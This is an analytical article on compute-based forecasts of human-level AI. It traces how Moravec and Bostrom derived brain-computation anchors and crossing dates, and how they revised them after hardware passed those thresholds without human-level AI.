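# How Forecasters Revise When a Compute Threshold Passes Without Human-Level AI

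## What does it mean to forecast AI from computing power?

Forecasting AI from computing power means estimating when machines will match human abilities. The forecaster estimates how much computation a human mind performs, measures how fast computers are improving, and works out when a machine will reach the mind's figure. The usual target is human-level AI, meaning AI that can do what humans can do across most tasks. The roboticist Hans Moravec began making such estimates in the 1970s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Ajeya Cotra later published similar forecasts. Computers have since passed several of the figures these forecasters named, in one case more than twenty years ago, but human-level AI did not arrive when they did.

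The argument has three parts: a compute anchor, a trend, and an assumption about timing.

A compute anchor is an amount of computation, usually taken from biology, that forecasters use as a proxy for what human-level AI requires. Some forecasters start from a piece of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain. Others count the signals that pass between neurons. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) compared four such methods and consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. But he found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, a 10,000-fold range. He also left out memory and the speed of moving data, which a real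 machine would need too.

The trend in computing power per dollar is the best-measured part of such a forecast. Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy from 1900 to 1997, using data on about 150 machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found that AI chips' performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years.

Nobody has a comparable graph for the remaining assumption, which is how soon capability follows once the hardware exists. Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, described the two ends of the range. The brain may use easy algorithms, so that human-level AI appears as soon as someone gathers enough hardware and tries a bit, or it may have big algorithmic secrets that would take unimaginable amounts of hardware to replace with brute force. Moravec (1998) was near the first end. In *Power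 and Presence*, a chapter of his book on robots, he held that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objected that the date also depends on how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and on how much computing power a builder needs at any given level of knowledge. There is no usable graph of either, and not knowing one of them is enough to spoil the prediction. This is a serious problem for a forecaster who offers a single year, but less so for one who offers a wide range and explains why it is wide.

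### Rates, totals and one division

These forecasts use two quantities that are easy to confuse, a rate and a total. The rate is how fast a machine computes. Older forecasts give it in operations per second (ops) or millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and newer ones in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The total is how many of these operations a job takes, regardless of how long it runs, and is measured in FLOP.

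Training the language model GPT-3, for example, took about 10²³ FLOP. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need a little over three years to do that much arithmetic. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that leads the TOP500 ranking, runs at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It would need about thirteen hours. A brain anchor is normally a rate, the speed at which a machine would have to run a finished mind. The computation needed to train that mind is a separate quantity, measured as a total.

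MIPS and FLOP/s do not convert exactly, but the discrepancy is small by the standards of this subject. Moravec's 1998 anchor was 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Grace used an empirical relation between the two measures to convert this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. She estimated that the price of computing was falling tenfold every four years, and at that rate the discrepancy equals about two years of price decline.

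To turn a requirement into a date, divide it by what machines can do now and count the doublings. Take Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the requirement, and ask when $1,000 will buy it. In 2020, by his figures, an Nvidia V100 chip delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000, which is 10¹³ for each $1,000. The shortfall is therefore

10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹³ = 100,

and a hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings. At 1.7 years each (Epoch AI's rate for 2023–2025, borrowed here for illustration), that comes to 11 years. Counting from September 2020, when Carlsmith published, the crossing falls around the start of 2032. A crossing is the date on which a stated kind of machine first reaches the anchor.

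The crossing date depends heavily on the inputs. It moves to about 2037 with a doubling time of 2.46 years, which Epoch AI had earlier found for graphics chips in general. With the faster rate, it moves to about 2043 if the anchor is 10¹⁷ and to 2020 if the anchor is 10¹³.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives a general formula for the number of years, T, until a machine can match a human brain at a human's cost: T = log(H/C) ÷ log R. H is the performance per dollar needed for that match, C is today's performance per dollar, and R is the factor by which performance per dollar grows each year. With growth at 16% a year and the extreme values of H and C, T ranged from −14 to 41 years. A negative value means that the crossing has already happened, and AI Impacts put the chance of that at 30%.

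A wrong growth rate can make a forecast as inaccurate as a wrong anchor can. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) describes Cotra's 2020 forecast as "a matter of simple division" once she had her inputs. He attributes most of what he considers a twenty-year error to one of those inputs, the rate at which algorithms improve.

### Four claims behind one date

A year that comes out of this division can support at least four claims:

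- Hardware: a machine with the required power will exist by year X.
- Arrival: human-level AI will exist by year X.
- Lag: human-level AI will follow within some stated time after the crossing.
- Floor: human-level AI will not come before year X.

For example, suppose that in 2000 a forecaster estimates that human-level AI requires 10¹⁵ operations per second, believes the largest supercomputer runs at 10¹², and expects capacity to double every year. Reaching the requirement takes a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings, so X, the year the forecaster expects a machine to be powerful enough, is 2010. Suppose also that engineers switch on such a machine in 2008, two years early, and that no human-level AI has appeared by the end of 2023.

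| What the forecaster wrote in 2000 | End of 2008 | End of 2010 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: the machine will exist by 2010 | True | True | True |
| Arrival: human-level AI will exist by 2010 | Open | False | False |
| Lag: human-level AI will follow within 15 years of the machine | Open | Open | False |
| Floor: human-level AI will not exist before 2010 | Open | True | True |

Crossing the threshold settles only the hardware claim. Two more years without human-level AI refute the arrival claim, but the lag claim can't be refuted for another thirteen. If the forecaster had written "soon after" instead of "within 15 years", there would be no definite date by which the lag claim could be proven wrong.

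The claims also depend on different parts of the argument. A correct hardware claim requires a good trend line and shows some skill at forecasting computers. It is no evidence about minds, because the machine would have reached 10¹⁵ operations per second whether or not a brain needs that many. The arrival claim is correct only if the trend holds, the anchor is large enough, and someone has written the software.

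The floor claim requires the anchor to be a minimum, and estimates from the brain do not establish one. Carlsmith says his methods do not directly indicate the smallest sufficient budget, because the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. Yudkowsky is confident that a builder who really understood cognition could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses. AI Impacts allows that better software than the brain's could make up for worse hardware. The invented forecaster was right that human-level AI would not arrive before 2010, but someone who thought it impossible would have been right about that too.

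In Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue, Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010, the year in which supercomputers were due to reach his anchor. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled the forecast of that period as a claim about hardware, that a $10,000 computer would have the necessary power by about 2020 or 2030. The forecast failed in 2010 on Yudkowsky's reading, but could not fail until 2030 on Moravec's. The readings differ partly because Yudkowsky's is about strong AI and Moravec's is only about hardware, and partly because Yudkowsky's date is based on supercomputers and Moravec's on $10,000 computers.

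### Which machine has to reach the anchor?

A forecast based on the largest supercomputer gives the earliest date. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, calculated that the best experimental supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008. He warned that AI researchers might not be able to use these machines and might wait up to a decade longer for the same capacity. A supercomputer that crosses the threshold therefore shows that the hardware is possible, but researchers may not yet have tried to build a mind on it.

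In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, which he took to mean a "brain" costing about $1,000. He asked why anyone would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one human when millions of humans were available for less.

Grace did not see why the price of a computer with the brain's computing power had to fall to $1,000. She calculated that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid about $50 an hour should be worth around $1 million, and that a $1,000 computer doing the same work 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about $0.16 an hour. Raising the threshold from $1,000 to $1 million makes the crossing date a bit over a decade earlier, without changing the anchor or the trend.

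Grace has the stronger argument, and Moravec's own paper contains a further reason to think so. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, to do the learning once and then copy the results into many cheap machines. A developer who can sell copies has reason to spend far more on the first mind than any single copy is worth.

The last of the three machines is the one an AI laboratory can afford. It is probably the most relevant and certainly the hardest to extrapolate, because it depends on budgets as well as chips. According to Moravec's figures, general computer power grew about a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, yet the power available to an individual AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Funding shrank and the number of research groups grew, so researchers who had once used $10 million machines were working on $10,000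 workstations by the late 1980s. A forecaster who extended the supercomputer trend over those decades would have learned almost nothing about the computers AI researchers were using.

The top of the public TOP500 ranking used to overstate the computing power AI researchers could use, but today it is more likely to understate it. The November 2026 list added only 27 new systems, the lowest turnover in its history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes this low turnover to AI data centres absorbing new hardware. Weng (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's installed AI computing power equals that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips.

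### What should change when nothing happens?

In October 2005, Bostrom added a postscript to his paper noting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the human brain. He also noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

A forecaster whose compute threshold passes without human-level AI can raise the threshold, apply it to a cheaper machine that has not yet reached it, allow a longer lag between the hardware and the AI, give hardware less weight relative to software, or abandon the method. The failed forecast is compatible with every one of these responses, because it rested on several assumptions together and its failure does not show which one was false.

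Grace offered a partial rule for forecasters who are sure that hardware has passed the human level uneventfully. They can rule out that hardware is overwhelmingly important, can begin to rule out that it is very important, and might expect human-level AI later than they did before. But it is hard to be sure, because plausible anchors span a factor of 10,000 and a forecaster can nearly always say that the true threshold is still ahead.

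Stating forecasts as probabilities helps a little in deciding how to revise them. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method as a way to estimate how surprising it would be if transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) had not arrived by a given year. He grants that the method treats computing power as the only major obstacle, and that there are probably others. On this approach, a forecaster should move some probability to later dates when a compute threshold passes without transformative AI. How much depends on how strongly the forecaster expected hardware to be enough, which many of the early forecasts left unstated. This leaves open what the forecaster should change, and how anyone else could tell whether the change was a correction or an excuse.

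## How did Hans Moravec's estimates and dates change from 1974 onward?

Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power a human mind requires from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second, and his date for a machine that powerful moved from about 1984 to the 2020s. The higher estimate accounts for only a small part of the delay. Moravec also kept lowering the price at which he expected people to build the machine, from a few billion dollars to $1,000, and cheaper machines reach a given level of power later.

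Moravec also gave dates for intelligent machines, which are harder to follow. Most fall between 2010 and 2050, and he based some on a comparison with biological evolution instead of a count of operations. Later writers have sometimes mistaken his hardware dates for predictions of when intelligent machines would arrive.

### A million PDP-10s

Moravec came to the question through his doctoral work at Stanford, where he was programming a vehicle to steer around obstacles using a television camera. Moravec (1978) complained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the program needed several minutes for each frame, so he often had to wait hours to learn whether a change had helped. His computer was a PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, which executed about a million instructions per second. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough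 for human-level AI, but Moravec thought they were about a million times too slow.

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, derived that factor in two ways. One was to measure computing by unpredictability: a rock does no computing, on this view, because anyone can predict what it will do next. If a device can move to any of N next states with equal probability, and the move takes t seconds, its power in bits per second is

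log₂N ÷ t.

In a microsecond, a PDP-10 could execute any of 2⁵ instructions on any of 2⁴ accumulators (the processor's working registers) and any of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possible next states, or 27 million bits per second. Moravec cut this to 8.5 million, because many different orderings of the same instructions produce the same result. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each of which could fire or not fire every millisecond:

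40 × 10⁹ bits ÷ 10⁻³ seconds = 40 × 10¹² bits per second.

This is 4.7 million times the PDP-10's figure, which Moravec called "about a million times".

His other derivation started from the retina, which performs simple operations such as detecting edges and motion. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex is a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, and that the eye processes ten images a second. The human visual system would then perform 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-point image. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this factor to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. The visual cortex is only about a tenth of the brain (Moravec 1978, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*), so the whole brain again came to about a million PDP-10s.

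A million machines each running a million instructions per second make 10¹² operations per second, the figure Moravec gave in 2004 for his first estimate. The 40 trillion bits per second is the same estimate in a different unit. It is about a tenth of the 10¹³ operations per second he later settled on, even though the number is larger.

The agreement between the two derivations is weaker evidence than it seems. The eye-based derivation reaches a million PDP-10s only after a rough tenfold reduction and a rough tenfold increase. The neuron-based derivation compares switching by the brain's parts with instructions executed by a finished computer, which uses its own parts inefficiently. Moravec recognized this inefficiency in *The Endless Frontier*, where he estimated that a PDP-10's raw circuitry had about 1,000 times the power of the finished machine, so hardware designed for the purpose might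 need far fewer parts than a million PDP-10s.

### Ten years, twenty years, or 2010

Moravec arrived at a date of 1986 for human-equivalent hardware by extrapolating the falling price of electronics. The price of each electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. In his 1976 essay, he expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as manufacturers put microprocessors into washing machines, stoves and cars, and then tenfold in the five years after that. In 1976, a million dollars bought a thousand small computers, each somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. After the thousandfold fall in price, it would buy the equivalent of a million of them, enough to match a human.

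In 2004, Moravec recalled first writing up the estimate in 1974 and thinking that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. The ten years match the 1976 essay, but the cost is more than a thousand times higher. The 1974 version may have been different, or he may have remembered the cost without the expected fall in computer prices, since a million computers at $1,000 each cost a billion dollars.

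By 1978 Moravec had two timetables in circulation. In *Today's Computers*, a revised version of the 1976 argument, he kept the million-dollar machine and the ten years, and suggested that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". In *The Endless Frontier*, he dropped the sudden fall in prices and assumed they would fall at the usual rate of tenfold every five years, or 10,000-fold in twenty. He calculated that a human-equivalent machine would take 10,000 supercomputers, which at 1978 prices of $10 million each would cost $100 billion. A 10,000-fold fall would bring that down to $10 million in about 1998, and he predicted such a machine "by the 21st century".

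Moravec's forecasts were inconsistent even within that essay. He also wrote that the computing power would be available at great cost within a decade, and that a human-equivalent machine built with specialised circuits might cost only a year's salary within twenty years.

Moravec made the 2010 forecast in the same essay, using a separate argument. He estimated that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, about as long again to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach humans. Technology seemed to him to be making similar progress every thirty years, with electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980. He extended the pattern by another thirty years and concluded, "By analogy we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010."

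This analogy is loose, because Moravec picked the milestones on both sides and the even spacing depends on treating the programs of the late 1970s as the counterpart of a simple vertebrate. But it gave him some allowance for software, which he could not have got by dividing one amount of computation by another. He acknowledged in the essay that a powerful enough machine would still need the right programs, and that people disagreed about how long these would take to write. If the $10 million machine came in 1998 and smart machines in 2010, he was in effect allowing twelve years for the programs.

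### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec recalled that by the end of the 1970s it was clear there would be no Apollo programme for AI. He still thought an effort like the nuclear weapons laboratories' could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years, which is consistent with the $10 million machine in *The Endless Frontier*. By the mid-1980s he considered even that unlikely. He decided to make the case more rigorously in a book, *Mind Children* (1988), for which he recalculated the computing power required, starting from the retina.

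Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a draft chapter of his later book *Robot*, gave the calculation in its final form:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a motion in its own patch of the image. One image therefore involves a million detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so one image takes 100 million instructions.
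3. The retina processes about ten images a second. Matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

According to his 2004 account, Moravec used the same billion operations per second for the retina in *Mind Children*, but scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and a larger neuron can presumably do more. This change raised the multiplier from 10,000 to 100,000, which accounts for all of the tenfold increase.

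The source of the original 10,000 is unclear. In the 1998 journal paper, Moravec put the brain's neurons at 100 billion and the retina's at 100 million, a ratio of only 1,000. With those counts, his estimate in *Mind Children* would have been 10¹², and the change to volume would then have raised it a hundredfold. The volume ratio is also approximate. A retina one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, which makes the brain 30,000 times as large. Moravec described the retina as smaller than that, but it would have to be less than a third of that size for the ratio to reach 100,000.

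Moravec's figure for the retina hardly changed in more than twenty years. In the 1976 essay, a PDP-10 took 160 seconds, or about 160 million instructions, to perform one operation over a million-point image. Ten such operations a second would require 1.6 billion instructions per second, close to the billion he used later. Almost all of the change was in the multiplier he used to scale the retina figure up to the whole brain, which was somewhat under 1,000 in 1976, 10,000 in 1988 and 100,000 in 1998. Engineers could test the retina figure by writing vision programs and timing them, but they had no such test for the multiplier.

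Moravec offered one check on his estimate, using chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec put Deep Blue's computing power at about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported the estimate.

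Kasparov's match against Deep Blue gives very little support to Moravec's estimate that the brain runs at 10¹⁴ operations per second, because nobody knows how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. His efficiency was about a third if the brain runs at 10¹³ operations per second, and about one in 3,000 if it runs at 10¹⁶. Neither figure is absurd, so the match could also have supported an estimate ten times lower or a hundred times higher than Moravec's.

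### Sandberg's objection

The journal that published the 1998 paper also printed comments and replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) questioned whether computing power was what held AI back. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned the use of the retina as a yardstick. He pointed out that the retina is highly optimised, repetitive and nearly flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do considerably more computing for its size.

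Sandberg made a rival estimate from the connections in the cortex. Its 30 billion cells seem to form columns of about 100 neurons, which he rounded to 10⁸ columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are

10⁸ × 10⁸ × 0.01 = 10¹⁴ links.

With 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction for each spike, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The total is sensitive to rounding because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Using the unrounded number of columns, 3 × 10⁸ (thirty billion divided by 100), would make the total nine times larger.

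Sandberg also argued that Moravec should have scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. That conclusion is backwards, because a smaller multiplier gives a smaller total, in this case 10¹² to 10¹³. The correction would have taken Moravec back to his estimate in *Mind Children* or below it.

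Moravec defended using volume by arguing that natural selection should favour the most computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes, because two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size. He agreed that the retina was untypical, and said he would use another part of the brain if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He did not know whether relying on the retina made his total too high or too low. It might be too high because the retina has to be thin and transparent and vision matters a great deal to survival, so the retina may have evolved to fit in more computation than ordinary brain tissue. It might be too low because the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent and may have evolved better designs.

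Moravec rejected counts of spikes because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful work. In his words, "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". This objection is a good reply to Sandberg, but it applies equally to the estimate Moravec started from in the 1970s, which he reached by counting how often neurons can switch.

It also answered Paul Hughes, another commentator, who suggested that structures inside each neuron might raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec based his figure on what the whole retina does, so it already included whatever the structures inside its cells contribute, unless the retina does something nobody has noticed.

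Sandberg's hundredfold higher figure would have delayed the crossing by less than seven years if computer performance kept doubling every twelve months, as Moravec believed it was doing in the late 1990s. If performance doubled only every two years, the pace he gave for the decades after the Second World War, the delay would have been about thirteen years.

### A harder target at the same date

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that, on the existing trend, supercomputers costing $10 million would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. This implies that the price of that computing power would fall 10,000-fold in twenty years, or tenfold every five years, the same rate he had assumed in 1978.

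Ten years later, in the 1998 paper, Moravec's requirement was ten times higher, but his date for a $1,000 machine was no later. He expected it in the 2020s, with 100 million MIPS in home computers "before 2030". He had added data from the 1990s to his price chart, which showed computing getting cheaper faster than before. At one doubling a year, a tenfold higher requirement delays the date by a little over three years, but the faster trend more than made up for that delay.

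| Year of statement | Requirement | Machine | Date for the hardware | What changed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, as recalled in 2004 | 10¹² ops | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 | First estimate, from switching in neurons and circuits |
| 1976, repeated in 1978 | A million PDP-10s, about 10¹² ops | $1 million machine | About 1986 | Expects prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years |
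| 1978, *The Endless Frontier* | The same | $10 million general-purpose computer | By about 2000 | Expects only the usual tenfold fall every five years |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10¹³ ops | $10 million supercomputer; $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010; by 2030 | Scales up from the retina by neuron count; no longer expects anyone to build a supercomputer for AI |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ ops | $1,000 machine | The 2020s | Scales up by volume instead; new data show prices falling faster |

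For most of this period, Moravec assumed that the price of computing fell tenfold every five years. At that rate, the effect of each change on his dates can be roughly calculated. His estimate of the computing required rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, which adds ten years. The price he assumed for the machine fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, more than a millionfold, which adds at least thirty. Adding forty years to 1984 gives 2024, in the middle of the decade he named in 1998. About three-quarters of the delay therefore came from his view of what people would pay, and the rest from his view of the brain.

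The table also helps explain a discrepancy in the 2004 account, where Moravec described the *Mind Children* forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The book has a $1,000 computer by 2030. If the price falls tenfold every five years, a $10,000 machine would come in about 2025, halfway between the dates he remembered, so he had the price wrong but remembered the forecast roughly correctly.

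Moravec's 2004 account was less complete about intelligent machines. He began by promising to explain how his expectations for human-level robotic intelligence had changed, but every date he then gave for human equivalence was for hardware. He left out the forecast of smart machines by 2010, then six years away.

### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue has Moravec present *Mind Children* in 1988 and predict strong AI for about 2010. Several readers correctly objected that the book contains no such prediction.

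*Mind Children* gives 2010 as the date by which a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second. The heading on page 68, "Human equivalence in 40 years", points to 2028. That date may also refer only to hardware, since it is close to the date for the $1,000 computer. Two pages later, Moravec described a robot that would work alongside people in half a century, with reasoning far better than a human's and perception and movement probably about as good. This is plainly a forecast of what machines will be able to do by about 2038.

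Moravec apparently did not expect anyone to use the supercomputer for AI as soon as it existed, so his forecast of the machine was probably not a forecast of AI in 2010. According to his 2004 account, he had given up on an AI supercomputer before he wrote the book. In 1998 he argued in print that such machines were too valuable to use for imitating one person.

But Moravec did once predict smart machines by 2010, in *The Endless Frontier*, ten years before *Mind Children*. In the next sentence he discussed the effect of "human equivalent computers" on space colonisation, so he seems to have meant machines at about the human level. Yudkowsky therefore has a date that Moravec really gave, but attributes it to the wrong book and the wrong argument. Moravec got the date from the comparison with evolution, and its failure is little evidence about whether supercomputers with the brain's computing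 power should produce AI.

By the 1990s, Moravec had greatly lowered his expectations for 2010. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), an article about Moravec's ideas, gave 2010 as the date for "universal" robots capable of complex tasks and 2040 for robots with human-level intelligence. In his 1998 replies to Hanson and the other commentators, Moravec hoped that by 2010 robots would perceive and move about as well as a lizard.

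The same replies contain his earliest date for human-level AI from this period. When a commentator asked why nobody should buy a supercomputer for AI straight away, Moravec answered that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020". A simple model gave him much the same date. In it, an ordinary research computer starts at 100 MIPS, the power available at a given price doubles every year, and full AI arrives at 100 million MIPS, about twenty years later. He included no delay for software because he assumed that a thousand researchers would make all the necessary discoveries while they waited for the hardware.

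Elsewhere in 1998 he allowed far more time. He told another commentator that *Robot* would set out four decades of robot evolution, which runs to the late 2030s. In the journal paper, Moravec compared advancing computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, and expected it to cover the highest peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048. His 1998 dates for human-level AI therefore span almost three decades. He based the early date on the assumption that ability arrives with cheap hardware, while for the later ones he allowed time for robots to develop in stages, roughly as animals did.

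### The 2026 interview

After *Robot*, Moravec largely withdrew from public life and worked on industrial vehicles at Seegrid, which he had founded. In April 2026, aged 77, he agreed to an interview. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) for the interviewer and expected the interview to appear in *New York* magazine. In the list, Gwern called Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast remarkably accurate and took Moravec's date for human-level AI to be about 2040.

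Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an interview from that month, reports that Moravec said AI is broadly on track and will not take much longer. He spends much of his day talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power, starship designs and where AI is going. He gave himself little credit for the forecast, saying that sometimes one just gets lucky.

Moravec did not foresee how computing power would produce intelligence. According to Huxiu, he expected programmers to build advanced AI from modules designed for particular abilities, and to write the machine's motives into the code. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks on the same corridor as Moravec at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec did not take them seriously. He saw them as a cargo cult, an imitation of a structure that nobody understood, and he was astonished when they led to ChatGPT.

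The 1998 exchange supports him. In his reply to Sandberg, Moravec wrote that systems more specialised than neural networks seemed to be "much superior for robots". He thought the brain was limited to masses of slow components, and that robots with fast serial processors had better options. His 1988 and 1998 hardware estimates did not depend on this view, because they compared what the retina and a vision program accomplish, without assuming a particular method. But his later dates relied on a picture of robots developing in stages, which did depend on how he expected people to build them.

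Moravec's remark that AI is on track fits more than one of his schedules. Forty years after *Mind Children* is 2028, and Platt reported a date of 2040.

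## What did Kurzweil, Bostrom and others predict from brain-scale computing, and how did they revise?

Between 1993 and 2009, at least five other writers used growth in computing power to estimate when AI might reach or pass the human level. They were Bostrom, Kurzweil, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. None of them responded to computers reaching the power of a brain by withdrawing a date for AI. Most had allowed extra years for software, or for researchers to get access to the machines, so brain-scale computing without human-level AI did not contradict their forecasts. They instead revised the hardware date, their stated confidence, or the kind of AI they expected by the forecast date.

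### Bostrom's thousandfold range

Moravec objected to estimating the brain's power by counting how often its parts switch. Bostrom made such a count in 1997 and used it as an upper limit:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second.

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true requirement might be much lower, because neurons often have to fire in large groups for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer could do that work once instead of repeating it for every neuron. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴, or 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, as the lower limit.

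To get down to 10¹⁴, engineers would have to replace groups of about 1,000 neurons with simpler modules that do the same job. Bostrom noted that they might not be able to design these modules until they had a whole working brain to simplify. In that case, the first human-level AI would need closer to 10¹⁷, and 10¹⁴ would be enough only for later versions. A supercomputer that passes 10¹⁴ without producing human-level AI is therefore only weak evidence against his argument.

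The fastest computer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes about six doublings, so he gave dates of 2004 to 2008. For the upper limit he gave 2015 or 2024, which fits the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, or 17.3 doublings. Exactly 10¹⁷ would give about 2014 and 2022. Bostrom also doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, so by his own account the later dates were less secure.

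Bostrom allowed a decade for AI researchers to get access to such machines, which brings the date to 2034 at the latest. That is very close to the end of the "first third" of the century, when his abstract placed superintelligence, but he did not show this sum, so the match may be a coincidence. He did not expect software to cause much more delay. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's structure and learning rules by about 2012.

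Like Moravec, Bostrom blamed AI's poor progress in the 1970s and 1980s on researchers' weak computers. He wrote that once they have human-equivalent machines, "the cause of AI's past failure will then no longer be present". If AI still made little progress on machines of 10¹⁴ or more, he would need a different explanation.

### Four postscripts in ten years

Bostrom added dated postscripts to the paper and left the original forecast in place, so readers can see what he changed.

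In October 1998, he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a computer capable of 10¹³ operations per second for 2000. This was in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it, and he left his forecast unchanged.

In August 2000, Bostrom judged that hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected. IBM was planning a computer, Blue Gene, that would exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second in about 2005. Because it would get its speed from many processors working in parallel, Bostrom proposed measuring progress by the computing power that a fixed sum, such as $100 million, would buy. He had made the same suggestion in a note to the original paper. His forecast was doing well at the time, so the change of measure doesn't seem to have been an attempt to rescue it.

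In the October 2005 postscript, Bostrom discussed Blue Gene/L, which ran at about a quarter of the speed IBM had planned but still crossed the lower threshold within his window. He also reported mixed new evidence about the requirement. A calculation from the early stages of hearing had agreed with Moravec's 10¹⁴, but the Blue Brain project in Switzerland planned to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in far more detail than Bostrom had assumed, on a computer running at 2.28 × 10¹³ operations per second. He estimated that simulating a whole brain in this detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

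That figure corresponds to a little under a million columns, or about nine billion neurons. Bostrom's own upper limit had assumed 100 billion neurons, which would raise the total to about 2 × 10²⁰. He did not estimate when supercomputers would reach the new figure. At his two doubling times, they would have gone from Blue Gene/L's speed to 2 × 10¹⁹ between about 2022 and 2030. He said only that a successful simulation would give hard evidence of an upper bound on the computing power needed. An upper bound could not have settled whether 10¹⁴ was too low.

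In March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had promised to outline "the case" for superintelligence in the first third of the century, and that this did not rule out a case against it. All things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

It is unclear whether Bostrom was clarifying his view or retreating from it, because the 1998 paper gave no probability for superintelligence to compare with "less than 50%." He presented the new figure as an explanation of his wording and did not connect it with the crossing three years earlier. The figure is also hard to test, since it covers both 45% and 5%. But he did tell readers that he had never meant to endorse the date as firmly as the abstract could suggest.

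### Hall's scale of three human equivalents

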